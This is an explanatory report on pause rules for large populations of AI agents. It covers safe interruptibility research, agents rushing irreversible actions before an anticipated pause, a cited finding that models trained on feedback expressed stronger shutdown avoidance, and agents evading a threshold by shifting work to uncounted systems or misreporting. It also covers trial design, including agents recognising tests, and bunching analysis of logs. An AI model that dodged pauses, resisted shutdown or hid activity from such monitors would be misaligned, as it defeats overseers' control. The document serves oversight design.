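When Deutsche Börse switches a volatile security to an auction, traders can still trade soon afterwards, at the single price the auction sets. If a scheduled auction, such as the closing auction, falls due in the meantime, trading moves straight into it. Traders can therefore still trade at the close, which they could not do after the second New York halt of 1997.

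This may be one reason why Clapham found no rush before such interruptions, although they were also very short.

An overseer could likewise collect agents' purchase orders, bookings and bids for computing time during a pause and settle them together at the end. The overseer would then see the whole batch before any of it took effect, and could remove anything suspicious. The method doesn't suit messages or file transfers, which have no common price to settle.

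### Delaying actions that nobody can reverse

Reid and colleagues recommend a delay before market actions and a clearance period before a purchase becomes final, so that an owner can cancel a deal it never meant to authorise. In their example, an owner mistakenly allows an agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000.

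If irreversible actions take effect only after a wait, as in the combined design, agents also can't rush them through just before a pause. The overseer can hold the pending actions until the restart and cancel only those that look dangerous.

How long the wait should be depends on how much warning agents get. In the running example, agents can forecast the total halfway through the hour. With a 30-minute wait, nothing they request after that takes effect before the pause, but with a 15-minute wait, they can still get everything through by requesting it within the next 15 minutes. If they instead spread their early actions evenly over the whole hour, only a quarter of those actions are still waiting when the pause begins under a 15-minute wait. In that case, when everybody rushes, rushing still saves an agent about 6.3 on average and costs 1.

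The system should count irreversible actions when agents request them, because a count of completed actions would be half an hour out of date.

Agents lose something from delays even when there is no pause. If an agent loses 0.01 by waiting before each of its eight actions an hour, it loses 0.08 an hour, about a third of the 0.23 it loses to pauses on average when L is 10. This is a good reason to delay only irreversible actions.

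The overseer could also raise c directly by charging for actions above an agent's usual number when the total is high. A fee of 0.5 on each of the three early actions raises c from 1 to 2.5, which raises the number of rushing agents needed to tip the population from 240 to about 440. The fee only deters agents that care about their owners' money, and owners whose work really is urgent also have to pay it.

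### Training agents not to learn from pauses

During training, agents may also learn to avoid pauses. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it receives no reward. Outdoor work therefore yields at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather have the boxes carried in.

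A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. Orseau and Armstrong's main idea is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, forced from outside, rather than as an event in the world that the agent should learn to predict.

Some learning methods ignore such forced changes already. Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, it updates the estimate:

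new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum is over all actions a′ available next, so Q-learning calculates the estimate as if the agent will take the best one. The estimate for going outside therefore stays high even if an interruption then forces the agent to do something else.

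A similar method called Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If that action is a forced shutdown, the estimate for going outside falls, and the robot learns to stay in. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the agent's uninterrupted behaviour.

Their guarantee holds only if the agent sometimes ignores the button early in training, because an agent that people interrupt every time it tries an action may never learn whether that action was worthwhile. The chance that the agent obeys rises towards certainty over time. Ignoring the button may be acceptable in a simulation, but an overseer couldn't allow it in a live marketplace.

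With several agents, one agent's interruptions can also change what the others learn. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, riding in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, so Adam stops braking even in snow. This can happen even if each car uses a method that is safe for a single agent.

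El Mhamdi and colleagues show that Q-learning still works despite interruptions if every agent can see what all the others do and explores enough. It fails if each agent sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents earn a reward for making the same choice, and interruptions keep forcing one to choose 0 and the other to choose 1. The first learns that 0 rarely earns the reward, without knowing that interruptions are the reason. El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by telling every agent when any of them has been interrupted and excluding those steps from learning. A pause that stops the whole population makes this signal easy to provide.

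Orseau and Armstrong warned that leaving steps out can cause its own bias, for instance by making some situations look impossible. The proof by El Mhamdi and colleagues avoids this because, in their model, an interruption depends on the situation and the agents' actions but not on how the step turns out. A developer who deleted every hour that ended in a pause would break that condition. The remaining records would contain no hours above 10,000 actions, so agents would learn nothing about very busy hours.

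### What carries over to language models

These proofs don't cover today's AI agents. Developers mostly train language models with policy-search methods, which directly make successful behaviour more likely instead of keeping a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. A language model can also learn about a pause by reading its instructions, so it might rush even if no pause ever affected its training.

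A pause still shouldn't lower an agent's score. If training counts a paused job as a failure, it rewards agents for finishing before the pause. It would be better to stop the clock during the pause, let the agent finish afterwards and score the result as usual. Discarding paused jobs would skew training toward short ones, because long jobs are more likely to be interrupted. In the running example, a pause interrupts about 2 percent of one-hour jobs but about 20 percent of ten-hour jobs.

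Armstrong earlier proposed giving the agent extra reward to make up for each interruption. The amount would have to be right, since an agent that received too much would have a reason to cause pauses.

Recent work on language models deals with shutdown rather than pauses that agents can anticipate. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tests whether adjusting a small model's internal activity makes it accept shutdown more often without changing its other answers. The model only chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented situations, which is very different from being paused in the middle of a task. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which further training on human feedback made models express a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, so ordinary training may make oversight harder.

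Reminders to hurry could also undo some of this training. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) explains that a message such as "Please answer faster" can make a model shorten its reasoning or stop early.

Safe interruptibility might not be what an overseer wants, even if it works fully. An agent that acts as if no pause will come won't rush, but it also won't withdraw a standing offer that it can't attend to during a two-hour pause. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this problem with interruptions that are scheduled or announced in advance. The agent should then prepare its current tasks so that the interruption does little harm, which they say may require "a completely different solution". A pause rule that agents know about is closer to this unsolved case than to the one they solved.

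### Carelessness, sabotage and outside deadlines

If agents lose little from a pause, they may stop trying to avoid one. The agents that shared a goal and each wanted 12 actions an hour held their total to about 7,960 because each would lose 20 from a pause. If that loss falls to 2, one more action gains the group 1 and adds at most 0.8 to its expected loss, so the agents take all 12,000 actions and almost certainly cause a pause. This is worst when the total measures use of something scarce, such as water in a reservoir, because the agents were protecting it by trying to avoid a pause.

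The overseer can restore that restraint by penalizing each agent for its own excess actions, whether or not a pause follows. A penalty of 1.5 for every action beyond ten an hour makes the eleventh not worth taking, whatever the other agents do. An agent that stays within its share then loses little from a pause that others cause.

Someone might also trigger a pause deliberately to hurt a competitor. Suppose agents are on course to take 9,500 actions in an hour. An owner with 100 agents could finish its own urgent work and then have each agent send six pointless messages, which would take the total past 10,000. A competitor with 200 agents would lose 2,000 if L is 10 but only 200 if L is 1, so lowering L makes sabotage less rewarding.

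Sabotage can also affect what a competitor's agents learn. In the two-car example, El Mhamdi and colleagues note that a malicious Adam could brake in a pattern that teaches Bob's car to drive dangerously. They argue that training agents not to learn from interruptions also protects against this.

A cap on how much each owner can add to the total would make a pause harder to trigger, but an owner could get around it by registering agents under several names. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The overseer would therefore have to verify who owns each agent. It would also need a separate limit for each owner, because the cap could hide a real surge from one of them.

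The hardest losses to reduce come from deadlines the overseer doesn't control. A court won't accept a late filing just because a marketplace paused its agents. But if only some agents have such deadlines, reducing the other agents' losses can still prevent a general rush. In the earlier example, 250 urgent agents with an L of 100 led the other 750 to rush too. If the overseer cuts the L of those 750 from 10 to 1, they do better by waiting.

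The overseer could also let owners register outside deadlines in advance and set aside a small allowance of actions for meeting those deadlines during a pause. Owners would be tempted to register too many deadlines, and an attacker might try to use the allowance, so a person should approve each action. If the allowance were 2 percent of normal traffic, or 160 actions an hour, one reviewer would have about 22 seconds for each.

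## Setting the level, testing the rule and watching the logs

The threshold in the running example is two standard deviations above the average of a count that a marketplace could easily make. These choices kept the arithmetic simple, but an overseer of real agents has to justify both what to count and where to set the threshold.

### What to measure

A plain count gives a message and a deletion the same weight. An hour with 10,100 messages would trigger the pause in the running example, but an hour with 7,500 messages and 500 deletions of customer records would not. If each deletion counts as ten actions, the second hour scores 12,500 and triggers the pause. Choosing the weights takes judgement, and agents can still do a lot with one action. A single message to 500 people counts once unless the overseer counts recipients. For payments, the amount of money is probably a better measure than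 the number of transfers.

An overseer can check whether a measure tracks harm by calculating it for past hours when something went wrong and for busy hours when nothing did. If the two sets of values overlap heavily, no threshold on that measure will work well. Most overseers will have few real incidents and will need to stage some.

Direct signs of trouble may be a better trigger than any total. In Vereckey's article, Chen advises regulators to look for evidence of disorderly trading rather than rely on the price level alone. Chen saw no obvious signs of disorder as the US market approached its threshold in March 2020, so the halts that followed may have been unnecessary. With AI agents, the signs might be refused log-ins, reversed payments, or agents contacting systems they have no reason to use. An overseer could require one of these as well as a high total before pausing everything.

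Another option is to base the trigger on how erratic activity is. *Price dynamics with circuit breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2024) models a market in which investors anticipate a halt. In the model, this anticipation adds less volatility when the halt depends on volatility instead of price. For agents, the equivalent measure would be how sharply activity changes from minute to minute. A rush would raise that figure too, so this trigger would need its own test.

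The overseer can also subtract predictable activity from each hour's total before applying the threshold. Suppose predictions based on the time of day and the number of customer orders have errors with a standard deviation of 500. A rule that pauses the agents when the total is 1,500 above the prediction would cause about 12 false pauses a year, the same as a fixed threshold of 11,000. But it would stop nearly every surge of 3,000 extra actions, while the fixed threshold would stop only half of them. The prediction mustn't depend on the agents' own recent activity, or they could raise their limit by gradually getting busier.

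### Which window to use

A rolling window catches bursts that a restarting window would split, but it causes more false pauses, because the total has many more chances to pass the threshold. If each minute's activity is independent of the minute before, a rolling total checked every minute would pass 10,000 about four times as often as the hourly totals do. The overseer would have to raise the threshold to roughly 10,700 to restore the original rate.

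The length of the window determines which surges stand out. An attack that adds 1,500 actions in five minutes raises an average hour's total only to 9,500. On the same assumption of independence, an ordinary five minutes has about 667 actions with a standard deviation of 289, so the attack would raise an average five-minute total by more than five standard deviations. Slow surges stand out more in longer windows. An extra 1,000 actions every hour is one standard deviation in the hourly total but nearly five in the daily one.

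This is a reason to use several totals, but each one adds false pauses. Three independent totals, each with a threshold two standard deviations above its average, would cause a pause in 6.7 percent of hours, compared with 2.3 percent for a single total. Raising each threshold to about 2.4 standard deviations would bring the rate back to roughly 2.3 percent.

### How high to set the threshold

In the running example, ordinary variation would take the total past 10,000 in about 199 of the year's 8,760 hours, but past 12,000 only about 0.3 times a year. The table compares these false pauses with the chance of stopping a dangerous surge that adds 3,000 actions to an hour. Its figures don't account for working hours lost to pauses; accounting for them would reduce the 199 to about 191.

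| Threshold | False pauses a year | Chance of stopping the surge |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1,390 | 98 percent |
| 10,000 | 199 | 84 percent |
| 10,500 | 54 | 69 percent |
| 11,000 | 12 | 50 percent |
| 11,500 | 2 | 31 percent |
| 12,000 | 0.3 | 16 percent |

The best choice depends on how much worse a missed surge is than a false pause. If one such surge is likely each year, and missing it would do as much harm as k false pauses, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

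9,500 + 333 × ln(8,760 / k)

Here 9,500 is halfway between the averages without and with the surge (8,000 and 11,000), and 333 is the variance of the total, 1,000², divided by the size of the surge. The best threshold is about 11,000 when k = 100, about 10,200 when k = 1,000, and below 9,500 when k = 10,000. An overseer who can't estimate k even roughly has no good reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

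The figures for high thresholds also depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. Suppose hourly totals have the same average and standard deviation but follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, in which extreme hours are more common. The total would then pass 10,000 about 216 times a year, which is hardly any different, but it would pass 12,000 about 16 times a year instead of 0.3. A year of records may contain too few extreme hours to show which distribution is right, so an overseer who wants a rare emergency stop should expect to revise the threshold.

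Dependence between hours changes how the hours above 10,000 are grouped, but not their average number. If such hours always came in runs of three, a two-hour pause after the first would cover the other two, and there would be about 66 pauses a year instead of 199. Dependence also makes short records less reliable. Four weeks would contain about 15 hours above 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 if the hours are independent and nearly 7 if they come in threes.

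### Why records from before the rule mislead

All of these estimates use records of agents that were not under a pause rule. In the stock-market model of Chen and colleagues, the chance of reaching the threshold during the day rises as the threshold gets tighter, and it rises faster when a circuit breaker is in force. Records made without a rule therefore understate the number of halts most when the threshold is tight, so a regulator who relied on them could set the threshold too tight.

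The running example behaves similarly. Suppose again that agents forecast each hour's total at the half-hour and rush when it is worthwhile, with c = 1 and L = 10.

| Threshold | Pauses a year expected from old records | Pauses a year once agents rush |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 199 | 550 |
| 10,500 | 54 | 156 |
| 11,000 | 12 | 33 |
| 12,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An overseer willing to accept 54 pauses a year would set the threshold at 10,500, based on the old records. Once the agents rush, the threshold would have to be about 10,850 to keep the number of pauses at 54. Nobody can work out this correction from the records alone, because it depends on what agents lose by being paused and whether they act to avoid that loss. The overseer should treat 10,500 as a starting point for a trial.

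### A trial with agents that know the rule

The trial needs at least five versions, or arms, which differ only in the rule and what the agents are told about it.

| Arm | What the agents are told |
|---|---|
| No rule | A notice of similar length that mentions no limit |
| Public threshold | The whole rule, including the level of 10,000 |
| Secret threshold | The whole rule except the level |
| Random threshold | The whole rule, with a new level each hour between 9,300 and 11,300 |
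| Graduated throttling | The chance of refusal at each total |

The overseer chooses the random range that gives the same 2.3 percent rate of false pauses as a fixed threshold of 10,000. If the range gave a higher rate, the overseer couldn't tell whether extra pauses came from the agents' behaviour or from a tighter rule. In the arm without a rule, the overseer records every hour in which the total would have triggered a pause. Throttling may never stop the agents completely, so the fairest way to compare the throttling arm with the others is by how much work the agents complete.

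The neutral notice matters because agents may react to any extra text. Ezaki and colleagues controlled for this in their server experiment by giving some agents a 69-word explanation of how a failed server could recover and others a 73-word reminder of rules they already had. In one setting, GPT-6 Luna agents missed 60.9 percent of deadlines with neither text, 51.6 percent with the reminder and 6.8 percent with the explanation, so most of the improvement came from the information about recovery. A repeat with new starting conditions gave almost the same figures.

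### How many runs it takes

A pause affects the whole population, so each run of the trial gives one result, however many agents take part. When all 16 Luna agents in that experiment chose the same server, their choices provided about as much information as one agent's choice. Even if the correlation between agents in the same run is only 0.05, 1,000 agents provide only as much information as about 20 independent ones. An analyst who counted every agent separately would greatly overstate the certainty of the results.

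Suppose each run covers five simulated hours. At the ordinary rate of 2.3 percent an hour, about 11 percent of runs would include a pause. If the agents rush as in the table above, about 28 percent would. So a difference between 10 and 30 percent is a reasonable target for the trial to detect. For a test that wrongly reports a difference 5 percent of the time and detects a real one 80 percent of the time, the number of runs needed in each arm is

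n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pause rates and m is their average. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, this is (1.109 + 0.461)² / 0.04, or about 62 runs per arm and 310 for all five.

| Pause rates to tell apart | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 and 30 percent | 62 |
| 10 and 20 percent | 199 |
| 10 and 15 percent | 686 |

Comparing each of four arms with the arm that has no rule creates four chances of a false positive, and correcting for this raises the requirement from 62 runs per arm to about 88. Ezaki and colleagues used 12 groups in each condition, which was enough because many of their effects were very large. With 12 runs per arm, a trial would detect a difference between rates of 10 and 30 percent only about a fifth of the time.

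They also matched their groups by using the same 12 sets of starting conditions in each. An overseer could do this by giving every arm the same sequence of tasks and customer orders. If the rule only adds pauses to runs that would have had none, matching reduces the number of runs needed per arm from 62 to about 37. The sets should vary in owners, tasks and wording, because an overseer can learn very little about other situations from 62 repeats of one.

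The overseer should decide what counts as success before the trial begins. In Chen and colleagues' model, a tighter breaker narrows the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices but raises volatility, so a researcher could make the rule look good or bad by reporting only one of these effects. For AI agents, the measures might include pauses, work completed, skipped checks, and the share of staged surges that the rule stops. If the overseer counted only pauses, a rule that causes few of them because it no longer detects anything would look like a success.

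### Simulated markets and smaller trials

Each five-hour run with 1,000 agents involves about 40,000 outward actions, so 310 runs involve more than 12 million. At one cent of computing per action, the runs would cost about $124,000. It is tempting to save money by running simulations with simple programs in place of the agents.

Dong and colleagues built a simulation of this kind, a stock market with price limits, that reproduced the main patterns they had found in the halts of March 2020. A simulation can test thousands of thresholds in an afternoon and show which ones are sensitive to small changes. It can also reveal mistakes in the rule, such as letting a backlog trigger a second pause. But the simulated agents rush only if someone has programmed them with a reason to. A good match with past halts doesn't prove that the reason is right, because different assumptions can produce the same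 pattern. The trial has to include real AI agents to show whether they rush.

Testing fewer real agents also saves money, but it changes the incentives. With 50 agents and everything else in proportion, the average total is 400, the standard deviation 50 and the threshold 500. Three extra actions from one agent could then raise the chance of a pause by up to 2.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 in the full population. Agents in the small trial would have more reason to hold back, so calm behavior there might not carry over to 1,000 agents.

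Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. The overseer can make the trial less conspicuous by using real past tasks, placing the pause rule among the other marketplace rules, and giving the agents several weeks of records that include earlier pauses, but they may still recognise it. The strongest check is to introduce the rule in real marketplaces on different, randomly chosen dates and compare the marketplaces that have it with those that don't have it yet. Each marketplace counts as one unit, so a trial with ten of them can detect only a large effect.

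### Looking for rushing in the logs

In their published study, Chen and colleagues measured how far the US market was from its nearest threshold at every moment, which avoided the bias of looking only at periods that ended in a halt. According to Vereckey, they used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, including all the times when the market fell and then recovered. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises.

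This still doesn't show what would have happened without a breaker, but the overseer of AI agents can find out from the arm that has no rule. The invented figures below show how many actions agents take in the ten minutes after the half-hour forecast.

| Forecast total | No rule | Public threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,330 | 1,340 |
| 9,000 | 1,500 | 1,490 |
| 9,500 | 1,580 | 1,930 |
| 9,800 | 1,630 | 2,450 |

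Activity rises in both columns because the forecast is high only when the agents are already busy. The evidence of rushing is the gap between the columns, which appears only near the threshold.

A second clue is whether agents have less to do in the following hour, as they would if they had brought work forward but not if they were responding to new orders. Agents are stopped in the hour after a pause is triggered, so the analyst should look instead at what follows hours that came close to the threshold without crossing it. Planned rushing should also be strongest among agents with the most to lose from a pause, such as those with a deadline in the next two hours.

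The analyst should choose how to measure distance before looking at the results, because trying several measures and reporting only the most dramatic can make chance variation look like a rush. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that hit their own price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure of distance, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold when the market index came within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. This suggests that when overseers combine limits on single agents with a limit on the whole population, each may change how agents respond to the other.

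### Looking for bunching

Economists have a standard way to measure bunching, mostly using tax records. Kleven (2016) reviews the method in *Bunching* and distinguishes two kinds of threshold. At a kink, each further unit starts to cost more, as when a higher tax rate applies to income above a certain level. At a notch, such as a pause threshold, crossing the line brings a fixed loss all at once.

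World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a beginner's guide, describes two steps. The analyst first chooses a window around the threshold in which people might have changed their behaviour. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the data outside that window, extends it through the gap, and compares it with what the records contain. In symbols, the number of hours in each band b of the total is

hours in b = a₀ + a₁b + a₂b² + … + D_b + error

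where the terms with a₀, a₁ and a₂ make up the smooth curve, and D_b, which is zero outside the window, is the excess or shortage in that band.

The table applies this to an invented log of 8,760 working hours in the running example, with a window from 9,600 to 10,600.

| Hourly total | Hours on the smooth curve | Hours in the log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,200 to 9,400 | 301 | 306 | +5 |
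| 9,400 to 9,600 | 227 | 222 | −5 |
| 9,600 to 9,800 | 165 | 172 | +7 |
| 9,800 to 10,000 | 115 | 214 | +99 |
| 10,000 to 10,200 | 77 | 14 | −63 |
| 10,200 to 10,400 | 50 | 21 | −29 |
| 10,400 to 10,600 | 31 | 24 | −7 |
| 10,600 to 10,800 | 18 | 20 | +2 |

There are 106 more hours than expected just below the threshold and 99 fewer just above it. The near match suggests that agents reduced totals that would have been slightly too high. Such a pattern takes time to become clear. After four weeks, the same behaviour would put about 16 hours in the band from 9,800 to 10,000, compared with the 9 expected from the curve. Chance alone would produce a count that high about 2 percent of the time.

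A mismatch between the shortage above a threshold and the excess below it can also suggest that some cases are missing from the records. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, studied US charities that had to file a longer tax form once their income passed $100,000. The shortage of charities above the line was nearly 70 percent larger than the excess below it. Many charities that should have crossed the line had disappeared from the records, probably because they filed late or not at all. If an overseer found 99 hours missing above 10,000 and only 60 extra just below, some activity might have moved to systems that the total doesn't count.

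The method assumes that one hour's total doesn't depend on the previous hour's, which is doubtful when agents postpone work. Marx simulated people who held down their income because of a threshold that was gone the next year. A sound test should report bunching in about 5 percent of samples from that second year. The usual tests falsely reported it in 20 to 29 percent of samples when people made up the reduction in the second year, much like agents catching up on postponed actions, and in 16 to 36 percent when the reduction carried over.

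Marx's solution is to compare changes from different starting points. In the running example, an hour with 4,600 actions at the half-hour needs 5,400 more to reach 10,000, while one with 4,900 needs 5,100. If agents are avoiding the threshold, the second-half counts should show a gap just above 5,400 for hours that start with 4,600 and just above 5,100 for hours that start with 4,900. If a payment service can't handle more than 5,100 actions in half an hour, the gap will be just above 5,100 in both.

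The analyst should also run the test at levels where no rule applies, such as 9,000 and 9,500. If bunching appears there too, the curve is wrong. The World Bank guide suggests changing the width of the window and the flexibility of the curve to see whether the result holds. An overseer with records from a comparable marketplace that has no rule can use them in place of the fitted curve, which removes the most questionable assumption.

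No version of this test will detect agents that stay well below the threshold, as a group with a common goal and imprecise control would. The overseer can detect this only by comparing the total with how much work the agents' owners wanted done.

### Honest agents and other false alarms

Most alarms from a bunching test may come from agents obeying the published limit. Suppose that among 100 marketplaces, 5 have agents that evade the rule, 20 have owners who openly told their agents to stop at 9,900, and 75 have neither. If the test detects real bunching 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, it will flag about 24 marketplaces. Of these, 16 have agents following their owners' instructions, 4 have agents evading the rule, and about 4 are false alarms.

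Since obedience and evasion can produce identical totals, the overseer needs other evidence. The simplest way to get it is to have owners declare any limits they set for their agents. A declared limit of 9,900 explains bunching at 9,900, so the overseer can concentrate on bunching that no declared limit explains. Owners could make false declarations, but the overseer can check them against the agents' instructions.

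Asking who is bunching also helps. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found clear bunching at the first kink of a US tax credit for low-paid workers, but only among the self-employed. Employers report wages to the tax authority, while self-employed people report their own income, and Saez shows that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the pattern. An overseer could likewise compare owners who report their own agents' actions with owners whose actions the marketplace counts directly. If only the self-reported totals bunch, owners may be misreporting their agents' actions rather than changing them.

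Bunching isn't always bad. From 2004, England required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent (later 95 percent) of emergency patients within four hours, and managers who missed the target risked being fired, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used bunching methods to study the policy and found that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department, doctors admitted more of them, and mortality fell by 14 percent. Someone who saw only the spike in departures just before the four-hour mark might have assumed that hospitals were cheating.

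To find out why fewer patients died, the researchers compared diagnoses and looked at times when hospitals had little room to admit anyone. A summary by IFS, a British research institute, reports that deaths fell most where waits fell most, and that the drop was unrelated to admissions. An overseer can likewise look at times when one explanation is impossible. If agents keep their total below 10,000 only by moving work to an uncounted system, the bunching should vanish when that system is down for maintenance, but it should continue if they are really doing less.

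The most useful safety check is to stage an unexpected burst of activity. Suppose agents are holding their total at 9,900 actions, just below the trigger. If a burst of 3,000 more actions still triggers the pause, the rule works despite the bunching. If the other agents cut back to make room for the burst, the total no longer works as a warning, whatever their motives.

### When to change or withdraw the rule

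Before the rule takes effect, while nobody is under pressure to explain a bad week, the overseer should write down the conditions for changing it. Based on the old records, a threshold of 11,000 should produce about three false pauses a quarter. If pauses are independent, eight or more would occur by chance in only about 1 percent of quarters, so it is sensible to investigate at eight. If the logs show rushing, lowering L is a better first response than raising the threshold, because a higher threshold also lets more surges through. If staged surges get past the rule more often than the trial predicted, the overseer should change the measure or lower the threshold.

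The overseer should run another trial after any change, however small, and whenever owners switch to a new AI model, because a population of agents can shift suddenly from waiting to rushing. In the running example, 240 rushing agents are enough to start a general rush, so the overseer should test a new model before it runs that many of the 1,000 agents.

Withdrawing the rule makes sense if it causes more dangerous hours than it stops. The evidence for this would be totals that exceed the threshold more often than in similar marketplaces without the rule, and pauses that have caught little except rushing. China's regulator suspended its rule after four trading days. An overseer can suspend a rule without abandoning it by continuing to record when it would have triggered. The overseer should tell the agents about the suspension, because those that still expect a pause will go on rushing. It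 should also keep a way for a person to stop the agents while the rule is suspended.

Publishing the conditions for withdrawing the rule gives owners who dislike it a reason to cause harmless pauses until the count reaches the limit of eight. When a single owner caused most of an hour's excess, the overseer should therefore leave that pause out of the count and deal with the owner separately.
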